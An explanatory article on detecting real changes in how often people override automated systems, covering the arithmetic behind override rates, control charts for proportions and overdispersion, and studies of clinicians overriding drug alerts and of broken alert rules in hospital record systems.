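# Detecting real changes in how often people override AI systems

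## What an override rate measures and what can move it

Many organisations that use automated systems let a person refuse the system's output. A doctor can dismiss a prescription warning, and a programmer can stop a coding assistant halfway through a task. An override is a recorded instance of a person rejecting, changing or stopping an automated system's output, and the reviewer is the person who can do this. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the exposure, which is the number of outputs or actions the reviewer could have overridden.

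The override rate is easy to collect because the software usually logs overrides already. It is also available long before anyone learns whether the decisions were right, since a bad loan, for example, can take years to default. A shift in the rate may therefore be the earliest evidence that a system has got worse, though it may also reflect a temporary rise in reviewers' workload. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks. Tracking an override rate is systemic oversight, but the rate is calculated from real-time decisions and so reflects the habits and pressures that shaped them.

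### What to count, and out of how many

Suppose software reads the receipts in an office's expense claims and marks each one "pay" or "refuse", and a clerk can change the mark. In one month the software marks 1,000 receipts and the clerk changes 68 of the marks. The exposure, which is the number of marks the clerk could have changed, is 1,000, and the override rate is 6.8%.

Counting by claim or by working session gives other figures for the same month. Suppose the receipts came in 250 claims of four, and the clerk changed at least one mark in 61 of them. Then 24% of claims had an override. If the clerk worked in 20 sessions and changed something in 19, then 95% of sessions had one. All of these figures are correct, but different changes affect them. If staff start to put eight receipts in a claim instead of four, the share of claims with an override rises to about 43% (assuming overrides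 are independent across receipts), even though the software and the clerk behave as before. The per-session figure is already so high that it has almost no room to rise, so a real deterioration would hardly show.

Hospital data have the same gap between denominators. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers infusion pumps that warn staff about the dose they have programmed. Staff overrode 73.6% of the alerts on average over three years, but the pumps raised 15,720 alerts over 264,470 infusions, so there were roughly 4.4 overrides for every 100 infusions. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* uses a completion rate per patient visit, which divides the visits in which a provider completed the prompted action by the visits in which the alert fired. If an alert fires three times in one visit before the provider acts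 on it, that visit counts as a success, whereas a per-alert rate would count one success in three.

The override rate also depends on what the numerator counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts an alert as overridden if the physician leaves the order unchanged, or changes it and then enters the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. The team's previous study counted only unchanged orders. Many physicians re-entered the prescription, so the wider definition counts a good number of apparent acceptances as overrides, even though the physicians' behavior is the same.

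An override rate calculated from a log leaves out any refusal that isn't recorded there. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output (the article is reprinted in full in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). A reviewer who disregards a recommendation may never press a button, which can leave no record of the refusal. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it.

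### Three quantities behind one number

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers override. Out of N outputs, eN are wrong, and reviewers override esN of those. The remaining (1 − e)N are correct, and reviewers override (1 − e)fN of those. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives the override rate r:

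r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Suppose the expense software gets 5% of its marks wrong, and the clerk changes 60% of the wrong marks and, through error or excess caution, 4% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 marks, 50 are wrong and the clerk changes 30 of them. The other 950 are correct and the clerk changes 38 of them. The clerk therefore overrides 68 marks, a rate of 6.8%. More than half of these overrides are of correct marks, even though the clerk is 15 times as likely to change a wrong mark as a correct one, because there are 19 times as many correct marks.

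The rate could rise to 9.6% because the software's errors doubled, or because the clerk became warier of correct marks while the software stayed the same.

| Situation | e | s | f | Overrides per 1,000 | Wrong outputs that get past the reviewer, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 4% | 68 | 20 |
| Errors double | 10% | 60% | 4% | 96 | 40 |
| Reviewer warier of correct outputs | 5% | 60% | 6.9% | 96 | 20 |
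| Errors double and reviewer catches fewer | 10% | 32% | 4% | 68 | 68 |

The count of 96 could come from software that now makes twice as many errors or from software that has not changed. The bottom row is more worrying. The error rate has doubled, but the clerk now catches 32% of errors instead of 60%, and the override rate is still 6.8%. The number of wrong marks that get through has more than tripled. So the override rate alone cannot identify the cause of a change, and a steady rate does not prove that the system is working well.

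The formula also gives the size of each effect. From the starting point, one extra percentage point in f adds 0.95 points to r, one in e adds 0.56, and one in s adds only 0.05. A clerk who caught every wrong mark would raise r only to 8.8%. When a system is mostly right, then, its override rate mainly measures how reviewers treat correct outputs, contrary to what most people who look at it assume.

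In the extreme case, reviewers override wrong and correct outputs equally often. Then s equals f, the terms in e cancel, and r no longer depends on how often the system is wrong. There is some evidence that reviewers can come close to this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that design. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones. An employer whose staff behaved this way could replace the fair system with the biased one and see little or no change in the override rate.

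A very low override rate can also mean that people aren't checking the system's output. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment tools, reports frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers before rejecting them. A log would record each of those rejections as agreement with the software.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's job as signal detection. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, the general readiness to object. When a reviewer becomes readier to object, s and f both rise. When a reviewer's sensitivity improves, s can rise while f falls, and the two changes may cancel out in r.

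Separating the quantities requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to find out is to have experts judge a sample of the overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of prescribing alerts, found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. If "appropriate" means that the alert was wrong, this share is e·s divided by r. For the expense clerk, it starts at 44% and would be 63% after a doubling of errors or 31% after a rise in caution, so an audit of overrides would tell apart the two situations that both give an override rate of 9.6%. The audit would be little help with the bottom row of the table, where the share is 47%, close to the initial 44%. Finding that problem requires checking the outputs the clerk accepted, of which 7.3% are now wrong instead of 2.1%, or seeding the clerk's queue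 with cases whose answers are known.

### Four explanations for a change

The possible causes of a change in e, s or f fall into four groups: workload variation, policy change, change in the reviewers, and model fault.

Workload variation is a change in volume, case mix (the proportions of different kinds of case) or time pressure while the system and the rules stay the same. Suppose the clerk changes 4% of marks on domestic receipts and 18% on foreign hotel bills. If foreign bills make up 20% of the total, the override rate is 6.8%. If a trade fair abroad raises their share to 40%, the rate rises to 9.6%, although neither the software nor the clerk has changed. Differences between kinds of case can be at least this large in practice. Across the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates ranged from 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts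 and from 2.1% to 87.1% for alerts about older patients.

A policy change alters the rules, defaults or incentives that govern when reviewers override. If the finance department starts to demand a written justification for every changed mark, the clerk will change fewer marks the next morning. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public job centres sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers were allowed to override it. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines, so a low override rate in such an office would have had several explanations unrelated to the algorithm's quality. Incentives can affect the override rate even without an explicit rule about overrides. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward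 quick acceptance of AI outputs.

Reviewers also change as they learn, tire or come to over-trust the system. A new clerk may alter many correct marks in the first month and far fewer in the third, once they know the expense rules. Over-trust affects s. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were incorrect.

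The effect of fatigue on the rate depends on which response takes less effort. A clerk can accept the expense software's decision without doing anything, so a tired clerk overrides less, and s falls. With a drug alert, overriding is often the easier response, because a doctor can clear the alert with a click. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false-positive alerts can in time make overriding habitual, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. In the formula, this is a rise in f. One therefore can't infer from a falling rate that reviewers are tired, or from a rising rate that they are alert, without knowing which response the screen makes easier.

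The effects of workload are sometimes hard to separate from changes in the reviewers. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two possible causes of high override rates, cognitive overload from the amount and complexity of the work and desensitisation from repeated exposure to the same alert. Overload should ease when the busy period ends, but desensitisation may persist because the reviewer has changed.

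Model fault is a worsening of the system's outputs, whether it comes from the model, its data or the software around it. For example, an update to the receipt reader might confuse decimal points with commas, read a €12.50 lunch as €1,250 and refuse it, even though the model that decides what to pay could be working correctly. In this case e rises, and r rises with it for as long as the clerk keeps noticing the errors. If the clerk gets used to them, or becomes too busy to correct them, r can drift back to its old level while the fault remains.

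### False alarms and detection delay

The first question, before looking for a cause, is whether the override rate has changed at all. Mohammed's *Statistical Process Control* describes the distinction that the engineer Walter Shewhart drew in the 1920s between common-cause variation, the noise that even a stable process produces, and special-cause variation, which comes from outside the process. If the true rate stays at 6.8% and there are 1,000 receipts a month, the observed rate will fall between about 5.2% and 8.4% in roughly nineteen months out of twenty. With 100 receipts a month, the range is about 2% to 12%, so an observed rate of 9.6% would be unremarkable.

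Any rule for raising an alarm will sometimes signal when nothing has changed, which is called a false alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a real change and the signal. Average run length is the mean number of cases or periods before the rule signals. It should be long when nothing has changed, because it is then the average wait for a false alarm, and short after a real change, when it is the average detection delay.

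A simple rule makes the conflict between these aims visible. Plot the override rate each week against its long-run median, and signal when six weeks in a row fall on the same side. A stable process lands above or below the median like a tossed coin, and Mohammed puts the chance of six consecutive points above it at less than 2%. That sounds safe, but every new week brings another opportunity for such a run. By coin-toss arithmetic, the average wait for a run of six on either side is 63 weeks. Now let the true rate rise, so that four weeks in five land above the old median. (In a small office with about 80 receipts a week, a rise from 6.8% to 9.6% would do roughly that.) The rule then takes 14 weeks on average to signal. Shorter and longer runs give different bargains:

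| Weeks in a row needed for a signal | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to a signal after the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | 63 | 14 |
| 8 | 255 | 25 |

Requiring four high weeks instead of six halves the delay but makes false alarms about four times as frequent. A real rise quickly produces a short run of high weeks, but chance also produces one fairly often, so a short run is weak evidence. Choosing how wide to set a control chart's limits around the expected rate involves the same tradeoff. More data per week helps, as does a chart that accumulates evidence case by case, such as a CUSUM, but for any given method and amount of data, a shorter delay means more false alarms.

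How much delay to accept depends on how much harm false alarms and late alarms do. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, and after several of them people start to dismiss new alarms, much as doctors do with drug alerts. A late alarm leaves a fault uncorrected for longer. A few months of extra errors may be tolerable for expense claims but might not be in a hospital, where a team could reasonably choose the four-week rule and accept three or four false alarms a year.

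## Drug alerts in hospitals: control charts for an override percentage

When a doctor enters a prescription on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. An alert appears if, for example, the drug interacts with another one the patient takes, the patient has a recorded allergy to it, or the dose is above a set maximum. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by leaving the order as it is. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that vendors or hospital staff write, rather than from models trained on data. Researchers have counted overrides of them since at least 2000.

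### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most alerts in most hospitals. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports 7,098 drug-interaction alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them (92.2%).

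A selective set of alert rules can make the override rate much lower. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports that physicians overrode 2,803 (15.0%) of 18,666 inpatient alerts between December 2013 and July 2015. One rule, on how much liquid to use to dissolve the stomach drug esomeprazole, accounted for 1,239 of those overrides. Physicians overrode that alert 98.3% of the time, and without it the overall rate would have been 9.0%.

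A high override rate doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* includes an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, with data from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians in that study overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney-function alerts. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Ratings also differ between studies of the same kind of alert. In two studies of intensive care units, both under way in the second half of 2016, 82% of drug-interaction overrides were rated appropriate in one and 0% in the other.

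An override can be appropriate even when the alert was correct. The most common reasons physicians gave Alanazi and colleagues were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). A physician who gives one of these reasons agrees with the warning and plans to act on it, even though the log records an override. Auditors therefore have to judge separately whether the alert was correct and whether the physician's response was reasonable.

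### Two records of change over time

*Evaluating Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lin, Payne and colleagues, 2008) compared override rates in 2001 and 2006 at VA Puget Sound, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. In 2006, 37,040 orders produced 908 critical alerts. Practitioners overrode 74 of 85 drug-interaction alerts (87%) that year, compared with 95 of 108 (88%) in 2001. The override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 69% (72 of 105) to 81% (341 of 420). Allergy alerts also became more common, appearing on 1.13% of orders, up from 0.25%, so the mix of alerts may have changed. The 2001 figures come from *Characteristics and override rates of order checks*, which attributes the override rates partly to alerts about topical drugs, such as skin creams, and alerts on prescription renewals.

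Lin and colleagues recommended that hospitals routinely monitor override rates. Two measurements can't show when the override rate for allergy alerts rose, or whether it often varied by 12 percentage points in the years between.

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed a continuous record of 2,706,395 alerts to 993 doctors at a large teaching hospital in Seoul. The alerts date from July 2016 to December 2017, roughly the first 18 months of a new record system. The system shows its warnings in a line beneath the order, with no pop-up to dismiss. The researchers counted an override whenever a doctor left the order unchanged, whether or not the doctor had read the warning. The overall override rate was 61.9%.

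A regression used to locate a bend in the trend placed it at month 12, after which overrides rose. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise appeared in outpatient clinics, wards and the emergency department, and among senior doctors and trainees. Turnover is an unlikely explanation, because Cha and colleagues excluded any doctor who had a month without orders. They report only minor software revisions and monthly updates to the drug database. They suggest that doctors had become familiar with the alerts and tired of them after a year of use, but the number of alerts also rose in that period, and they did not check whether the alerts had become less accurate.

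### Building a p-chart

A hospital that tracks its override rate week by week needs to know how much the rate can vary by chance. The standard control chart for a proportion, the p-chart, assumes that doctors override each alert with the same probability p, independently of the other alerts. The number of overrides among n alerts then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin.

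The first step is to estimate p by dividing all the overrides in the baseline period by all the alerts in it. The second is to calculate the standard error, which is the typical distance between a week's observed rate and p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The third step is to draw limits three standard errors above and below p. A week outside the limits is a signal. If the weekly rate is roughly normally distributed, a stable process crosses the limits about once in 370 weeks. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) points out that Shewhart's original argument for three standard errors did not assume a normal distribution. It used a general inequality, which guarantees only that a stable process stays inside the limits at least about 89% of the time.

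Suppose a hospital with well-chosen rules has a baseline override rate of 8% and shows 2,000 alerts a week. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000), or 0.61 percentage points. Three standard errors are 1.8 points, so the limits are about 6.2% and 9.8%. The hospital expects 160 overrides a week and investigates if there are fewer than 124 or more than 196. With 500 alerts a week, the standard error doubles to 1.2 points and the limits widen to about 4.4% and 11.6%. When the number of alerts varies from week to week, the hospital calculates separate limits for each week.

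A chart also detects a real change sooner when the hospital has more alerts. If the true rate rises from 8% to 10%, the larger hospital's chart signals in about 60% of weeks, so the average wait for a signal is less than two weeks. In the smaller hospital, 10% is still well inside the limits, and the average wait is nine or ten weeks.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37.4%) between 2020 and 2024, with yearly rates between 34% and 40%. A p-chart would put the limits at 27.8% and 46.9% for 2020, when there were 232 alerts, and at 31.5% and 43.2% for 2024, when there were 612, so no year comes close to a signal. However, emergency clinicians overrode 4% of their alerts and rheumatologists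 57%, so the overall rate depends on each specialty's share of the alerts.

Some override rates are too close to 0% or 100% for the chart to detect both rises and falls. For example, if doctors usually accept only 0.3% of 2,000 weekly alerts, the lower limit for acceptances falls below zero, so a week in which they accepted none would still count as normal.

### When a stable process keeps signalling

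The binomial model doesn't account for changes in the mix of patients or the doctors on duty, or for one patient triggering the same alert several times. Responses to repeated alerts are far from independent. Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians overrode a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of the later repeats for the same patient in the same year, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first alert.

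These influences produce overdispersion, which is more variation between periods than would be expected from independent cases with one fixed rate. Suppose the hospital's true rate still averages 8% but normally drifts from week to week with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 2,000 alerts, the observed rate now has a standard deviation of √(0.61² + 1²), or 1.17 points. The old limits are 1.8 points from the centre, which is now only 1.56 standard deviations, so about one stable week in eight falls outside them.

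| Alerts per week | p-chart limits | Stable weeks outside, if the true rate is fixed | Stable weeks outside, if it varies by one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 4.4% to 11.6% | 1 in 370 | 1 in 49 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% to 9.8% | 1 in 370 | 1 in 8 |
| 10,000 | 7.2% to 8.8% | 1 in 370 | more than 2 in 5 |

More data makes the problem worse, because the binomial part of the variation shrinks while the drift stays the same size. In Seoul, with about 150,000 alerts a month, the limits would be less than 0.4 percentage points above and below 61.9%, so almost any seasonal change would cross them.

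*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from outside drug alerts. For each of 20 weeks, it lists how many of about 280,000 patients English emergency departments saw within four hours of arrival. The overall share was 95.3%, and the p-chart's limits are roughly 0.12 points either side of that. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside the limits, although the weekly share ranged only from 94.6% to 96.2%.

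### Three ways to widen the limits

A hospital should first check whether its data vary more than the binomial model predicts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on the choice of intravenous fluids in a community hospital network, compared the observed variation in the share of orders with the binomial expectation. The ratio of observed to expected variation was above the upper 95% confidence limit, so the team replaced the p-chart with a chart that the statistician David Laney designed for such data.

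Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, traces the excess of false alarms to a rate that itself changes over time. His p′ chart (pronounced "p-prime") measures the excess and stretches the limits to match:

1. For each week, subtract the baseline rate from the observed rate and divide by that week's standard error. If the binomial model holds, the resulting scores have a standard deviation of about 1.
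2. Take the absolute difference between each week's score and the next, average these differences, and divide by 1.128. (For independent normal data, the average difference between neighbours is 1.128 standard deviations.) This gives the scores' actual standard deviation.
3. Multiply the distance from the centre to each p-chart limit by that number.

For the emergency departments, the multiplier is 10.6. This widens the limits to 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall within them. Laney notes that if the data are binomial, the multiplier is 1 and the result is an ordinary p-chart.

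A second remedy drops the binomial formula and estimates the limits from the variation between weeks. The traditional individuals chart does this by averaging the changes from one week to the next, but it treats a week with 50 alerts like a week with 5,000. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) describes a version that scales each change by the number of cases in the two weeks. On the proportions tested in the paper, its limits matched those of Laney's chart. In an example from a Danish children's diabetes clinic, average blood sugar in April 2020 looked like a signal on the traditional chart. The clinic had seen far fewer patients than usual that month because of the Covid-19 lockdown, so the new chart's limits for April were wider, and the point fell within them.

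The beta-binomial model describes the drift explicitly. It supposes that each week's true rate is a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the overrides are then binomial around that draw. The variance of the weekly rate becomes

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how strongly responses within a week resemble each other. A drift of one percentage point around 8% corresponds to a ρ of only 0.0014. With 2,000 alerts, that is enough to multiply the variance by 3.7 and move the limits to 4.5% and 11.5%.

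If every week had the same number of alerts, Laney's chart would give the same limits on average, but the two methods give different limits when the number changes. Suppose a holiday week brings only 500 alerts. The beta-binomial limits become 3.3% and 12.7%, because the drift is still one point and only the binomial part of the variation has grown. Laney's chart applies the multiplier from the busy weeks to the larger standard error and gives limits of 1.0% and 15.0%, which could hide a serious change. A hospital whose alert volume varies widely therefore has a reason to prefer the beta-binomial model if the drift affects all its alerts together.

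If the hospital knows what causes the drift, it can model that too. *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions* (2018) proposes a chart in which both the expected proportion and its spread depend on other measured variables. A hospital could include the number of alerts per patient as one of these variables, so that the control limits change with it.

### What wider limits can hide

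Wider limits slow detection. When the limits allow for drift, a rise in the override percentage from 8% to 10% triggers a signal in only about one week in ten, even with 2,000 alerts a week. The average wait for a signal grows from less than two weeks to more than nine. This delay is unavoidable if the drift is real, because a single week at 10% is then weak evidence of change.

A more serious problem arises when the baseline contains a real shift. Suppose the hospital's rate was steady at 7% for 12 weeks, then a new rule annoyed doctors and the rate was steady at 9% for the next 12. The average is 8%, and the spread between weeks is the same as if the rate had drifted at random by one point. A beta-binomial model fitted to all 24 weeks therefore treats the shift that the chart should have caught as normal variation, and gives limits of about 4.5% and 11.5%.

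Methods that compare neighbouring weeks are less affected by this. Only one of the 23 week-to-week changes spans the shift, so Laney's chart and the I′-chart would put the limits near 6% and 10%. The centre line at 8% would still be wrong for both periods, and several shifts would widen these limits too. When the normal drift is slow, successive weeks resemble each other, so these methods underestimate the variation, set the limits too narrow, and false alarms return. Zwetsloot and colleagues endorse estimating limits from between-period variation only where that variation reflects ordinary causes and sampling error.

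*Closing the Fluid Gap* contains a possible example of such a shift. At one of its three sites, the share of orders for the recommended fluid rose from about 20% to 44% after a national guideline appeared, but before the project's own interventions began. Any test that pooled the two periods would show a rise like that as overdispersion.

Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals on a risk-adjusted rate of patient events. Several were outliers before a correction for overdispersion, but only two were afterwards, one worse than expected and one better. Some of the hospitals that were no longer outliers may have had ordinary results, and others may really have differed, but the correction doesn't distinguish between them.

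### Does workload move the rate?

A hospital can separate ordinary drift from real change more easily if it knows what causes the drift. Workload is a likely cause. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians named time pressure and information overload as causes of alert fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency-department alert whose override rate depends on how many patients there are and how ill they are.

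In the most detailed test, Ancker and colleagues studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners in primary care at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. The researchers calculated how often each clinician accepted alerts and related this to several measures of work. The override rate here is 100% minus the acceptance rate.

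Clinicians' workload made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders or drug alerts. For every 100 additional patient visits a year, a clinician's acceptance rate was multiplied by 1.01 for reminders (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.02) and by 1.00 for drug alerts (0.97 to 1.04).

The number of reminders per visit mattered much more. Each additional reminder multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82). Each five-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year multiplied it by 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95). For a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders, one more per visit would correspond to accepting 14%, so the override rate would rise from 80% to 86%. That six-point rise would fall outside the limits of a p-chart for 2,000 reminders at 80%, which are less than three points from the centre.

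For drug alerts, the estimated effect of repeats was similar in size (0.84 per five points), but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.03. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, and this gap remained after adjustment for the other measures. A change in who receives the alerts could therefore also change the acceptance rate.

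These are differences between clinicians, not changes in the same clinician between quiet and busy weeks. The workload measure was also annual, so a clinician with few visits a year may have worked part-time under intense pressure. The null result is therefore good evidence that clinicians with larger annual caseloads do not override more, but weak evidence about overrides during a short surge on a hospital ward.

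Other results are mixed on whether override rates rise with the number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts. Removing such alerts lowers the rate partly by arithmetic, though, because people override them most. In Seoul, the doctors who received the most alerts had the largest rises in override rate.

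The evidence on habituation is mixed too. Of the six reminders that the New York centres introduced during the study, acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That was a flu-vaccine reminder, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So a hospital that introduces a new alert should allow for a decline in acceptance, but it can't assume that one will happen or predict how long it would last.

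Alerts per visit and the share of repeated alerts are worth recording alongside the override rate. If either rises with the rate, variation in workload is a plausible explanation, and splitting the rate by kind of case can test it.

### Choosing a baseline and resetting it

A baseline should come from a period in which the rules, the software and the definition of an override stayed the same. Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. Some hospital teams accept fewer, and *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia* treats 12 points without a signal as a stable process. With only 12 weeks of data, an estimate of the week-to-week standard deviation can easily be 20% too low. Limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are then only 2.4 away, and false alarms occur about once every 61 weeks instead of once every 370.

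The number of alerts matters as well as the number of weeks. The 2001 override rate for allergy alerts at VA Puget Sound came from only 105 alerts. When the calculation allows for that small sample, the 2006 rate is 2.8 standard errors above the 2001 rate, just short of a three-standard-error signal. If the 2001 rate is treated as exact, the gap is 5.6 standard errors.

The next step is to plot the baseline and look for shifts and outliers. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise removing points that have an identified cause, such as a week when the alert software was down. They caution against removing points just because they look unusual, since this biases the estimates and usually makes the limits too narrow. If the plot shows a step, as in the example with rates of 7% and 9%, the hospital should find out what happened and set the limits from the period that matches current practice.

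The hospital should start a new baseline when it deliberately changes something that is likely to move the rate, such as the set of active rules, the design of the alert or the group of doctors who see it. It should first compare the rates before and after the change, because the new baseline would otherwise hide the change's effect. Small updates don't justify a new baseline. The Seoul hospital's drug database changed every month, and resetting it each time would never have left enough data to set limits.

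After an unplanned shift, the hospital should keep the old limits until it has found the cause and decided to accept the new level. Seoul's rise after month 12 had no confirmed cause, so resetting the limits then would have treated an unexplained change as normal. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether the baseline still fits, using recent data that did not trigger a signal. An increase in false alarms is one reason to check. If the fit has changed only slightly and the difference has no practical importance, the limits can stay.

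Automatic resetting is riskier. Suppose software recalculates the limits every week from the previous 26 weeks, while the true override rate rises from 8% by 0.03 percentage points a week. After two years the rate is 11.1%. Because the centre line rises too, a chart with 2,000 alerts a week would signal only about once in those two years, and staff could easily dismiss the signal as chance. With limits fixed at the original baseline, the chart would almost certainly signal within the first year. A CUSUM with the same baseline would usually catch such a slow rise sooner.

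## Broken alert rules in two US health systems: what monitoring found

The charts described so far track what clinicians do with alerts. Hospital teams that look for broken alert rules usually chart how often each rule fires, or produces an alert. For alerts that appear on screen, this count is the denominator of the override rate, but it doesn't show whether anyone overrode them.

A broken rule can often be detected from the number of alerts, the denominator of the override rate, even when the rate itself barely changes. The hospital in the earlier example has 2,000 alerts and 160 overrides a week. Suppose one rule produces 40 of those alerts, and clinicians override two of them. If a software update silences the rule, the hospital's override rate goes from 8.0% to 8.1%. The rule's own override rate becomes undefined because it no longer produces alerts. But its weekly alert count drops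 from 40 to zero, which is more than six standard deviations if alerts arrive independently (the standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its mean).

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that malfunctions often persist for long periods and that an alert's failure to fire is particularly hard to detect. They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers. According to Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced malfunctions at least once a year.

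### Twenty-one anomalies in Oregon

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined 226 alert rules at Oregon Health and Science University, which has a 576-bed hospital in Portland. The data covered 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule active for one month) from January 2010 to July 2015. The study included only rules still active at the end, so it could not find faults in rules that staff had already withdrawn.

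One expert looked at a plot of each rule's firing count and picked out 21 anomalies, where the count departed from its own history or from what the rule's purpose suggested. The team then searched edit dates, work logs and change notices, and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinicians. Four of the 21 were malfunctions, eight were false positives (expected changes in alerting), and nine remained unexplained. No analyst or user had noticed any of the malfunctions before the study.

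One malfunction involved enoxaparin, a blood thinner. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a standard form that records who is managing the treatment. Staff had put a dummy entry for the drug in the list that doctors search, and ordering it triggered an alert pointing to the form. During routine maintenance, a new list replaced the dummy with the real drug, which the alert rule didn't include. Alerts fell from roughly 60–100 a month to fewer than 10, all from doctors who had saved the dummy entry as a favourite. The paper dates the fall to May 2015 but the new list to July, and does not explain why the fall came first.

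A second rule reminded staff to give patients their flu vaccine before discharge. An analyst switched it off after each flu season and had to remember to switch it back on. It stayed off in the winters of 2011–12 and 2014–15 because the analyst was on leave both times.

The third rule prompted for a recent height measurement in a blood-cancer clinic, where many drug doses depend on body size. It stopped firing in March 2014, when the "department" it was tied to closed. Departments in this record system are mainly labels for scheduling and billing, so one can close without any visible change in the clinic. A notice of the closure went out, but *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian 2016), the thesis behind the paper, reports over 200 such notices a month, and analysts had to work out for themselves which ones affected their rules.

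The fourth malfunction made a rule fire more often. The rule prompted doctors to prescribe an antiplatelet drug to patients with coronary artery disease, and had been firing about 200 times a month. On 10 October 2010, someone edited it so that a prescription for an anticoagulant would also satisfy it. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled, starting that day. It later fell to just below its old level. Nobody could explain the rise or the fall.

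The false positives had ordinary causes. An alert about a shortage of the anaesthetic propofol stopped firing because the shortage ended. Another alert, which warned emergency staff that a heart tracing had no matching order, fired less often after nurses gained permission to order the test themselves.

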